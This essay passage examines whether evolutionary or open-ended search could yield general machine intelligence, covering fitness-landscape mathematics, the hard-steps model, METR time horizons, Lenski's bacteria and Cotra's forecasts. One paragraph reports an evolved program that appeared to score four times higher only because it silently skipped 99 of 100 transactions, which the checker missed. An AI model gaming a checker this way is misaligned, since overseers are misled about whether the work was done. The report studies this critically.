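When every correct bit counts, progress is quick at first. With k bits wrong, a copy has a chance of about 0.37 × k/100 of correcting one and changing nothing else. The average wait is therefore about 270/k trials, which is about five trials when 50 bits are wrong and 270 when only one is. A common approximation for the total, e × n × ln n, gives about 1,250 trials for n = 100 bits. The true average is nearer 1,070, partly because some copies correct two bits at once.

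When bits count only in order, only one bit can raise the score at any moment, and a useful copy must change that bit without changing any earlier ones. The wait for each improvement so rises from 100 trials at the start to about 270 at the end. About half of the later bits are already right by chance when the search reaches them, so the search needs only about 50 improvements.

Parallel machines speed up the two kinds of search differently. If the ordered search tests 1,000 copies per round, nearly every round finds the next bit, and the search finishes in about 50 rounds. This takes less serial time but more computation, with 50,000 trials instead of 8,600. Finishing in far fewer rounds would take much more computation, because a copy that corrects two particular bits at once is about 100 times rarer than one that corrects a single bit. When only the complete string earns a reward, the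 trials can run in any order, so a billion machines are a billion times faster than one. But at a million trials per second each, they would still need tens of millions of years.

Natural evolution cannot have worked mainly by blind guessing. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each had been an independent guess, together they could have found a string of 100 to 133 bits, whereas the human genome can hold billions of bits. Shulman and Bostrom point out that Baum ignores the possibility that evolution occurred on many planets, but even 10²⁴ planets would add only about 80 bits. That much luck could explain one or two very improbable steps, but not the whole design.

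### Flat landscapes

A fitness landscape is the relationship between genetic sequences and their reproductive success. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) examines how the time evolution takes to find a new biological function grows with the length of the genetic sequence, L.

The sequences use the four letters of DNA. Each mutation either spreads through the whole population or dies out before the next one appears. The target includes every sequence that differs from an ideal one in at most a fraction c of its positions. In the simplest version, all sequences outside the target are equally fit, so the population wanders at random until it reaches the edge of the target.

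The result changes sharply at c = 3/4. If a fraction d of the letters is wrong, a mutation corrects one with probability d/3, because only one of the three possible replacements is right. It spoils a correct letter with probability 1 − d. These are equal when d is 3/4, so random change keeps pulling the population back to about three-quarters wrong. A target that extends that far is easy to find. For any narrower target, the expected wait grows exponentially with L. The supplement, *Detailed proofs for "The time scale of evolutionary innovation"*, gives these expected numbers of steps:

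| Length of sequence | c = 3/4 | c = 1/2 | c = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 letters | 183 | 7.4 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000 letters | 2,666 | 1.3 × 10⁶⁵ | 5.9 × 10¹⁷⁰ |

An average bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters. Chatterjee and colleagues allow at most 10¹⁴ generations in four billion years. If 10²⁴ independent blind searches ran for all that time, the chance that any of them would find a target of that length is below 10⁻²⁶, even if half the letters could be wrong.

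Having many targets helps less than one might expect. If m targets lie at random among the sequences, each with a slope around it that selection can follow, the expected wait is at least

exp(2 × (3/4 − c)² × L) / m

where c now measures how far each slope extends. With 1,000 letters, slopes that reach halfway and a trillion targets, this still comes to about 10⁴² steps. Exchanging genetic material between individuals speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to L, which makes little difference to a number that large.

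In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the biologist Claus Wilke (2014) objects that the long waits follow from the assumed flat regions. Other researchers have shown that on a smooth landscape with one peak, the search time grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. A theorist can get almost any answer by choosing the landscape, so Wilke thinks only experiments can show which kind occurs in nature. He cites bacteria that evolved a new ability in the laboratory and an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

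The mathematics partly supports him. *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length*, a set of slides by the paper's co-author Andreas Pavlogiannis, gives a condition for landscapes where each additional correct letter multiplies fitness by r. In a population of N individuals, the wait grows exponentially with sequence length only if c × (1 + r^(N−1)/3) is less than 1, where c is the target's width as a fraction of the sequence's length. If each correct letter adds 1 per cent to fitness and the population is 1,000, the target must be narrower than about 0.015 per cent of the sequence's length. For a sequence of 1,000 letters, that is less than one letter, so a slight slope across the whole landscape removes the exponential wait. If the slope covers only sequences near the target, the population still has to reach the slope by chance.

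Wilke also cites the Avida experiments, but their results are consistent with both positions, because EQU evolved only when simpler functions also earned rewards. For machine intelligence, the question is therefore whether early, partial versions of a general learner already do something useful, and answering that in detail would require knowing a good deal about how to build one.

### Starting again from nearby

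Chatterjee and colleagues propose that evolution avoids exponentially long waits through a regeneration process, in which it repeatedly starts from sequences that are almost right. For example, copying a gene can produce a spare that is only a few mutations away from a new function. Most spares mutate in useless directions, but the genome keeps producing more.

If a starting sequence of L letters is k mutations from the target, each attempt has a chance of at least 1/(4L)ᵏ of reaching it directly. For 1,000 letters and two mutations, that is 1 in 16 million, so about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ attempts make failure practically impossible, even without selection. The number of attempts needed grows as a power of L instead of exponentially, but it can still be very large. With ten mutations, this minimum chance falls to about 1 in 10³⁶.

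Wilke calls this a tautology, because it amounts to the claim that evolution succeeds where the landscape allows it. He is right that the proof does not show how often a useful sequence lies close to an existing one, which he considers the main open problem. The proof does show that being close is not enough, because a single attempt usually wanders away and the search must start again from the same place. An evolutionary search with an archive can do this easily, by returning to a stored program as often as needed. Nobody can check in advance whether any stored program lies within a few changes of a general learner.

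Pavlogiannis shows that breaking a problem into pieces also stops the wait from being exponential, provided that many short stretches evolve independently and keep their solutions once found. Blind guessing would need about 10³⁰ attempts to find 100 bits together, but only about 1,000 for each of ten separate groups of ten bits. Splitting the problem helps only if each group does something useful by itself.

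All these calculations fix the target and the sequence length in advance. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* argues that evolution also creates new spaces to search, citing the origin of animals as an example. Animal genomes are about twice as large as those of their ancestors and have new kinds of circuits for controlling genes. A larger space could contain easier routes as well as many more useless sequences, so it is unclear whether fixed-length models overestimate or underestimate the wait.

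### Chaitin's evolving programs

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin studied programs with no fixed maximum length. His model keeps one program at a time. Each program calculates a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. There is no maximum fitness, and no algorithm can find the best program of every length. Each mutation is a random program that takes the current program as input and produces a new one. Short mutations are more likely than long ones, but even a short one can rewrite the whole program.

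Chaitin compared three ways to reach a level of fitness that no program shorter than n bits could reach. Exhaustive search, which keeps nothing from earlier attempts, takes about 2ⁿ mutations. Cumulative evolution, which keeps each improvement and mutates it again, takes between n² and n³. A designer who always chooses the best mutation takes about n. For 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ mutations for exhaustive search, between 10,000 and a million for evolution, and 100 for the designer, so building on earlier improvements saves far more mutations than choosing the best one each time.

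These numbers are counts of mutations and don't measure time. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* explains that the model's programs have unlimited resources, so a single trial can take any amount of time. Some mutated programs never finish, and no ordinary computer can always identify them, so Chaitin assumes an oracle that can. A real search has to stop slow programs after a time limit and will lose some good ones. The model also lets one mutation make a coordinated change throughout a program, which a copying error in DNA cannot normally do, though a language model sometimes can. Chaitin's result is a good reason to believe that cumulative search can be fast in principle, but it cannot be used to predict when such a search would produce general machine intelligence.

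### Hard steps in Earth's history

Earth's history might show how long the necessary steps take, at least in nature. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about five billion years after the Earth formed, roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) write in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that Carter thought this timing needed an explanation, because the pace of biological evolution and the lifetimes of stars seem to depend on unrelated processes.

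Carter argued that if intelligent life typically evolved in much less time than a star lasts, we should have found ourselves on a much younger Earth. It would be a strange coincidence if the two times were about equal. He concluded that intelligent life typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so it hardly ever appears. Where it does appear, it must do so before the star dies, and probably late in the star's life.

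Carter explained the long wait by a small number of hard steps. These are necessary transitions so improbable that each would normally take longer than the time available. The chance of completing n of them within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. On the few planets where all n happen in time, the steps are roughly evenly spaced, and the last comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. With one hard step, that average is halfway, which fitted Carter's figures. Later models suggest that the Earth will stay habitable for only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. That would put the arrival of humans 70 to 80 per cent of the way through, which fits two to four hard steps.

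Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made a more formal estimate in 2021, in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare*. They combined the dates of several major transitions with deliberately vague starting assumptions about how long each should take, and concluded that the expected transition times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They said the opposite conclusion would require much more conservative starting assumptions, evidence that the transitions happened earlier or more than once, or some other explanation for the long gaps.

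Mills and colleagues offer another explanation, that the environment may have set the timing. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest, which is about what Carter's model predicts. But if the early Earth could not support complex cells or animals, these could not have appeared until geological changes, such as the build-up of oxygen, made them possible, and might then have appeared fairly readily. This would also explain why humans appeared late, since the conditions they need took a long time to develop.

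The case for hard steps also relies on each candidate having happened only once. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so they are unlikely to be a hard step. But a transition may look unique because the other lineages that made it have died out. Mills and colleagues propose a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but do not claim to have disproved it. *The Cosmic Zoo* goes further and argues that complex life is nearly inevitable, though it accepts that nobody can predict which organisms will evolve.

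The disagreement matters a great deal for a simulated replay. If the delays came from geology, programmers could supply the right conditions from the start and skip much of the wait. If they came from improbable steps, a replay would need either more time or more luck. Running many shorter worlds in parallel could improve the odds, but it would take far more computation. With three hard steps, a world that runs for a tenth of the time has a thousandth of the chance, so matching one full-length run would take a thousand such worlds and a hundred times as much computation.

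However, four of the five candidates came before the first brains. A simulation that began with simple animals would skip them, leaving only the step to humans. That is less reassuring if the list is incomplete, or if the simulated animals are a worse starting point than the real ones were. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) also suggests that intelligent life is more likely to arise on an unusually favourable planet than by extraordinary luck on an average one. If Earth was such a planet, the programmers would have to reproduce whatever made it favourable, and they might not know what that was.

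### Why observers always find success

Shulman and Bostrom explain why the success of evolution on Earth is such weak evidence of how hard it was. Intelligence might evolve easily, with a smooth path from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that it appears on most planets with life. Or it might be so hard to evolve that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces it. In both cases, every civilisation that examines its past will find that evolution produced intelligence. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

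How much our own existence can tell us about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve depends on an unsettled dispute in philosophy. Suppose a universe has a million planets with life. If intelligence evolves easily, half of them produce a civilisation, and if it is hard to evolve, only one does. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Since observers exist in both cases, our existence does not favour either. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours the case with more observers, here by 500,000 to 1.

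The second assumption would save the argument that intelligence is easy to evolve, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that many people will be suspicious of an assumption that does this with almost no reference to biology. Without it, they find the evidence consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. The evidence does rule out many particular versions of that claim, so they think evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

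### What clever animals can add

Some of that evidence comes from animals, such as octopuses, that evolved intelligence independently of us. Our ancestors must have passed every necessary step for us to exist, but we could exist even if octopuses had never become intelligent. If their level of intelligence required extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising to find it in a second lineage on the same planet.

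Shulman uses octopuses, crows and elephants to argue that this level was relatively easy to reach from a common ancestor resembling a flatworm. A hard step to this level is therefore unlikely to have come long after the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. The octopus is the best example because crows and elephants share a much longer evolutionary history with us, including the same basic brain plan.

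Shulman gives three ways to read this evidence. First, human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve. Second, the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be the hard one. As far as anyone knows, it has happened only once, and other animals cannot show how likely it was. Third, the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was easy to extend. All its descendants would then have inherited that advantage, and their successes would not be independent evidence of how often such a nervous system evolves.

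An engineer's best strategy depends on which reading is right. If intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, a search could start from almost any simple learner and make steady progress. If the step to humans was the hard one, a search might reach the level of a crow as expected and then make no further progress for an unknown length of time. If the ancestor happened to have a favorable design, most of the difficulty lies in choosing the starting design, and a simulation that began with the wrong one could run for 320 million simulated years without producing anything as clever as a crow.

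## Why open-ended search is harder to forecast than scaling

Nobody knows how long a simulated world would take to produce something as clever as a crow. Forecasting AI progress from larger training runs is easier because forecasters have past results to extrapolate from. They fit a curve to a measured input (usually computation) and a measured output (such as a test score), and they rely on developers repeating the training process without changing it much.

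### Extending a curve

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the resources used in training it. A simple version is:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and C is the computation used in training. E is the loss that would remain however much computation was used, and a and b are numbers fitted to earlier runs. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation would cut the part of the loss above E by 11 per cent, and a hundred times as much would cut it by 21 per cent. Developers can fit the curve to small runs and predict the loss of a large one before starting it. Fuller versions have separate terms for model size and the amount of data.

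OpenAI has published figures on how its models' perplexity, another way of expressing this loss, has improved over time. According to *AI #196*, the company also called on other developers to do the same and proposed perplexity as a measure of the pace of progress. But nobody can tell from a lower loss which jobs a model can do.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure that more directly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates it. Software engineers make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR averages the times of the successful ones. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks,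 it had no usable measurements and took an expert's value instead. AI systems then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person t minutes. The time horizon, 2^(α/β) minutes, is the value of t at which p is one half. With α = 4 and β = 0.5, for example, the time horizon would be 2⁸ minutes, a little over four hours, and the system would complete about 73 per cent of 64-minute tasks and 27 per cent of 17-hour tasks.

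Kwa and colleagues found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Suppose it now stands at 16 hours. To reach a working month of 167 hours, it would have to double about 3.4 times (log₂(167/16)). That would take a little over 13 months if it doubles every four months, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two METR estimates of the task horizon's doubling time, both from the same record. They are 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023, the latter with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the newest models can now complete tasks of about a working week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours to a working month in seven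 or eight months.

### Where the curve can fail

A test stops being informative when models can do most of it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already seemed much too low. METR had estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, going from the bottom of that interval to the top takes more than 14 months, which is longer than the faster of the two extrapolations above. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to measure how good a model is, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Without enough of them, nobody could tell whether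 the apparent acceleration was real.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI from which systems could do it, and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty may also change unexpectedly for month-long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026).

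It is also unclear how well a high score predicts useful work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unlike real jobs, since a program can score all of them and none involves working with anyone else. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. OpenAI's figures for its own research raise the same doubt. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

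These figures suggest a horizon of about three hours on real research, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tests. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff may have given their agents harder jobs as the models improved. A constant gap would only push back the forecast dates. If real horizons were always a tenth of those on the tests, and both doubled every four months, real horizons would lag by about 13 months. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is growing. If so, real horizons are also growing more slowly than the test curve implies.

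Finally, the inputs may stop growing. Carl Shulman argues that AI is especially likely to arrive in this period because developers are moving through the possible amounts of computation much faster than before. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument holds only if developers are scaling up every input they need. He thinks they also need original thinking about intelligence, and that it has grown far less than computation.

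*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons and more computation for the rest. If computation stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to nearly nine months, and time horizons would reach a working month in about 29 months. That is probably optimistic, since researchers also need computation to find better algorithms. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computation, because developers will no longer be able to increase that share quickly.

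### What an evolutionary search has to extend

The input to an evolutionary search is fairly easy to measure, though researchers disagree about the unit. Some count the programs a language model proposes, while *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for counting the text the model processes.

The output of open-ended search is much harder to measure. A coding agent's benchmark score cannot rise above 100 per cent. POET's count of courses created and solved has no upper limit, but a higher count does not show that the walkers are getting closer to general intelligence. On an intelligence test, the programs would probably score zero for most of the search, like the bacteria in Clune's example, so forecasters would have no trend to extrapolate during that time.

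The process also changes between experiments. Tierra, Avida, POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine have different worlds, kinds of program and tests, so their results do not form a single series. Researchers often report too few runs to show what a typical one achieves. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers gave a single number for a standard circle-packing problem, and that the results for CodeEvolve, a similar system, show only the best run. Even within one run, an open-ended search changes the problems it is solving, so early results may be a poor guide to later ones.

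Researchers have begun to measure how much a larger budget helps when the problem stays fixed. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of evolving programs with the same language model on five problems. They ran each method 40 times on each problem, for 200 iterations a run, and calculated the expected best score for any number of runs of any length.

The benefit of extra runs varied widely between problems and methods. On a problem about scheduling work for language-model servers, the best of 40 runs with a method called OpenEvolve scored 0.06 per cent more than a single run typically did. On a problem about sending data cheaply to many places, going from one run to 40 raised the score of another method, EvoX, by 53 per cent. EvoX was the worst of the three methods on that problem with one run and the best with 40. Continuing a run often stopped helping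 well before the end. On a problem about ordering database transactions, the third method, AdaEvolve, made the best use of the full budget when each run stopped after 40 iterations.

The most impressive result in the study was a false one on the transaction problem, where AdaEvolve found a program that scored more than four times as high as any earlier one. The program had scheduled only one of every 100 transactions, and the automatic checker did not detect the omission. Anyone forecasting progress by fitting a curve to the scores alone would have mistaken this error for a breakthrough.

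Progress was also uneven within the 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied. They call the usual pattern "jackpot-then-flat". A typical run found its best program about three-quarters of the way through on the mathematical problems and about halfway through on the contest problems.

*Position* (2026), which argues that language models should improve through evolving agents, reports a smoother curve. Its method kept improving as the number of evolution steps increased from 1 to 12, while a competing method soon levelled off. Using a larger model to propose changes also helped. Forecasts need this kind of evidence, but 12 steps are very few, and people chose the tasks.

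### Predicting how often without predicting what

Arguably, no amount of data would let us forecast what an open-ended search will produce, because Hughes's definition requires the search to keep producing things that are harder to predict than the earlier ones.

Hughes and colleagues' definition limits predictions of what will appear, but not of how often something will appear. A program could produce one new aircraft design every month, each more surprising than the last, and it would still be easy to predict how many it would produce over the next year. Insurers similarly estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. The definition also requires that a longer history make each later artifact easier to predict, so a forecaster who keeps watching should improve.

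This reply works for only some forecasts, because knowing how fast a search produces new things is not enough to predict how many of them will be general learners.

### Lenski's bacteria

Richard Lenski, who led the Avida study of EQU, also started an experiment with real bacteria in 1988. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes the procedure. The experiment began with twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population to fresh food, where it grows back a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the bacteria had reached 73,500 generations when the pandemic interrupted the experiment.

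To measure fitness, the researchers grow evolved bacteria and their ancestors in the same flask and compare how fast each increases. Average fitness over the first 50,000 generations closely followed a power law, which can take this form:

w = (1 + b × t)^a

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With illustrative values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.005, fitness would be 1.59 after 20,000 generations and 1.74 after 50,000. Under this formula, fitness keeps rising indefinitely, but more and more slowly. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that a hyperbola, which levels off at a maximum, also fitted the data well, but the power law fitted much better.

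The power law also accurately predicted fitness far into the future when researchers fitted it to only the early part of the record. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, Lenski describes a simple model that could account for the curve. Families of bacteria with different useful mutations compete, so some of those mutations are lost, and each further useful mutation helps less as the bacteria become fitter. Fitness rose in visible steps during roughly the first 2,000 generations, but over a longer period the many small gains averaged out into a smooth curve.

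The same curve showed no sign that the experiment's most famous event was coming. After some 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use the citrate in its food, which *E. coli* normally cannot do when oxygen is present.

It is hard to estimate how often something happens from a single occurrence. In Lenski's long-term experiment with E. coli, one of twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, by which time the populations had lived through about 372,000 generations between them. If the chance was the same in every generation, the average wait for a single population could plausibly have been anywhere from 100,000 to 15 million generations. If other mutations had to come first, the chance was not constant.

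Whether we can forecast general intelligence depends partly on whether it arises more like fitness or more like citrate use. A good measure of average progress should show it approaching if it comes from many small improvements, but if it needs a few rare changes, the average could improve smoothly for years without showing how close those changes are.

Even the successful forecast predicted only how well the bacteria would compete with their ancestors. *The stagnation paradox* points out that fitter strains do not necessarily grow faster on their own, and quotes a finding that the evolved populations produced fewer cells than the ancestor when researchers grew them separately. Similarly, a program that reliably beats its predecessors may not be getting better at anything else.

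### A forecast with an unknown number of steps

Benson-Tilsen suggests a way to deal with missing steps. If he were building a model of when general intelligence will arrive, he might start with a mixture of Erlang distributions, and then stretch it according to how many people do original AI research over time. An Erlang distribution gives the waiting time for a certain number of events that happen at random but at a steady average rate. If a search needs n steps and completes λ of them a year on average, its chance of finishing within t years is:

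P = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(n−1)/(n−1)!]

The number of steps matters a great deal. With an average of one step every two years, the chances are as follows:

| Steps needed | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 99% | over 99% |
| 5 | 11% | 56% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 3% | 54% |
| 1, 5 or 10, equally likely | 34% | 53% | 84% |

The bottom row averages the other three, which suits a forecaster who has no idea which of them is right. It gives a much higher chance of early success than the five-step row, and also a higher chance of a long wait.

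Suppose five years pass without success, and nobody can tell how many steps the search has completed. A forecaster who knew that the search needed five steps would become more optimistic, because it has probably completed some of them. The chance of success in the next five years would be 51 per cent, up from 11 per cent for the first five. But a forecaster who began by thinking 1, 5 and 10 steps equally likely would become more pessimistic, because the failure almost rules out the one-step case. That forecaster's estimate would fall from 34 per cent for the first five years to 28 per cent for the next five.

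The rate is just as uncertain as the number of steps. At one step every ten years, the chance of completing five steps within twenty years falls from 97 to 5 per cent. Some searches may also be unable to reach general intelligence however long they run. If the chance of this is one in four, the 84 per cent in the table falls to 63.

Forecasters who use the model have to state separate assumptions about the number of steps, the rate, and whether the search can succeed at all, so someone who disagrees with a date can see which assumption they dispute. The model does not provide numbers for any of these assumptions, and Benson-Tilsen says he has almost no idea how much more understanding is needed.

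### Rates that change

A steady rate is unlikely if computation keeps growing. For a changing rate, the formula still works if λt is replaced by the average number of steps expected over the whole period. Suppose computation doubles every year, the search needs five steps, and it starts at one step every two years:

| Effect of more computation | Steps expected in 5 years | Chance of finishing in 5 years |
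|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 11% |
| Each tenfold increase adds 0.1 steps a year | 2.9 | 16% |
| The rate rises in proportion to computation | 22.4 | over 99% |

The middle row resembles the results from Geb, where complexity rose only with the logarithm of the world's size. Proportional growth is more plausible when many machines can search independently for the same next step, but the time taken by steps that must run one after another eventually limits it.

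Progress might also change the rate, because a better search could find the next step sooner. Suppose the first step takes two years on average and each completed step makes the next one come 1.5 times as fast. Five steps then take 5.2 years on average, compared with ten years at a constant rate, and ten steps take 5.9 years instead of twenty. It then hardly matters whether five steps remain or ten. If each step instead slows the rate to 0.8 times its previous value, five steps take 16 years on average and ten take 67, so the number of steps matters even more than at a constant rate.

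POET was closer to the second case, since its harder courses needed more training and new ones appeared a little more slowly. The best evidence for acceleration comes from ordinary AI development. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its research.

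That finding deserves some caution. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's wider range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess was that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version. People were also still directing the research. The report shows that AI can speed up work on its own successors, which makes scaling harder to forecast too, but not that an evolutionary search would speed itself up in the same way.

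### Measurements that would help

The makers of an open-ended system could test a forecast by publishing a curve after the first fifth of a run and comparing it with the rest. The early data on Lenski's bacteria allowed this kind of test, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does something similar with METR's time horizons. It fits a trend only to models from before coding agents took off and compares it with later ones.

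They could also repeat the same search at several budgets, with the largest at least a thousand times the smallest, and count the new problems it created and solved at each budget. This would help show which row of the table on computation is closest to the truth. Oved and colleagues recommend reporting results for every combination of runs and iterations, which researchers can work out from saved records without rerunning anything. Independent checks on the winning programs would catch tricks like the missing transactions.

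To test how rare a step is, researchers can restart the process from before it happened and see how often it recurs. Biologists can do this with frozen bacteria, which revive when thawed. An archive makes it easy with programs. If researchers restarted a search a hundred times from the ancestor of an important program and the same ability reappeared in three of them, they would have a rough estimate of the step's rarity, which they couldn't get from a single occurrence.

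The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt to compare what people and AI agents spend to achieve the same improvement. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. METR estimated that people's work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Agents that started from an already highly optimised version were cheaper than people only for budgets of up to $3,300 at best, and some made no real progress. Similar cost records for an evolutionary search would show whether each step cost more than the last.

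None of these measurements would show directly whether a search was producing better learners. To test this, researchers could keep the language model fixed, give agents from different generations a kind of problem none of them had met, and measure how much experience each needed to reach a set standard. If the amount needed fell steadily over many generations, forecasters would have a trend worth extrapolating.

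The ability to create good problems would be another useful indicator, since open-ended search depends on it. Current models are weak at this. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 29 per cent of those that involved building environments to train or test models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful.

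## Dates and probabilities that forecasters have given

Forecasters usually assume that general machine intelligence will come from training larger networks. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, the source of the evolution anchor, is a partial exception because she gave some weight to the idea that training would take as much computation as evolution did.

### Cotra's forecast of 2020

Cotra asked when a project could first afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many copies would together amount to transformative AI. According to Epoch AI, she put the chance of this at about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

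Her six comparisons with biology shared 90 per cent of the weight. Three assumed a neural network about as powerful as the human brain and together got 65 per cent. The evolution anchor and a comparison with the size of the human genome got 10 per cent each, and a comparison with one person's childhood learning got 5 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that all six were far too low.

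The evolution anchor had so little weight that it hardly affected the median. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The forecast barely changes if only the most plausible anchor is kept, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days.

In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 account of Cotra's report, Alexander tried some inputs he found more believable, including a spending limit of 0.1 per cent of GDP instead of 1 per cent and a slower fall in the price of computation. The overall median moved only to about 2065, but the evolution anchor alone now implied that transformative AI would probably not arrive this century. This is the closest Cotra's framework comes to a date for a search as wasteful as natural selection. It covers only the cost of the computation, so a replay of evolution that also had to simulate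 a rich world, or wait for many generations, could take longer.

Cotra thought her model was too optimistic about early dates, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and too pessimistic about late ones, because by then researchers would probably have found a route other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Open-ended search could be such a route. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the report, made a stronger version of this argument. He expected somebody to discover better methods first if existing ones would not succeed until the 2050s. Alexander wrote in 2026 that no such change of method had yet happened.

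### Her revision, and the input that was wrong

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised her estimates of the probability of transformative AI to 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She gave three main reasons: AI had progressed surprisingly fast, training on short tasks might be enough, and she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative. The part of the increase that came from lowering the bar is not evidence about the speed of AI progress.

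Under the new numbers, the cumulative probability rises by nearly 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only 1 point a year until 2050. A sharp drop in the yearly increase makes sense if developers can no longer increase computation quickly, but one commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* thought this drop too steep because nobody can be very confident about when that slowdown will happen.

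Alexander's 2026 retrospective compares Cotra's forecast with what happened, using a 2025 analysis by John Crox based on data from Epoch AI. Cotra expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 1.3 times as useful every year, but the actual figure was about 3. She expected effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

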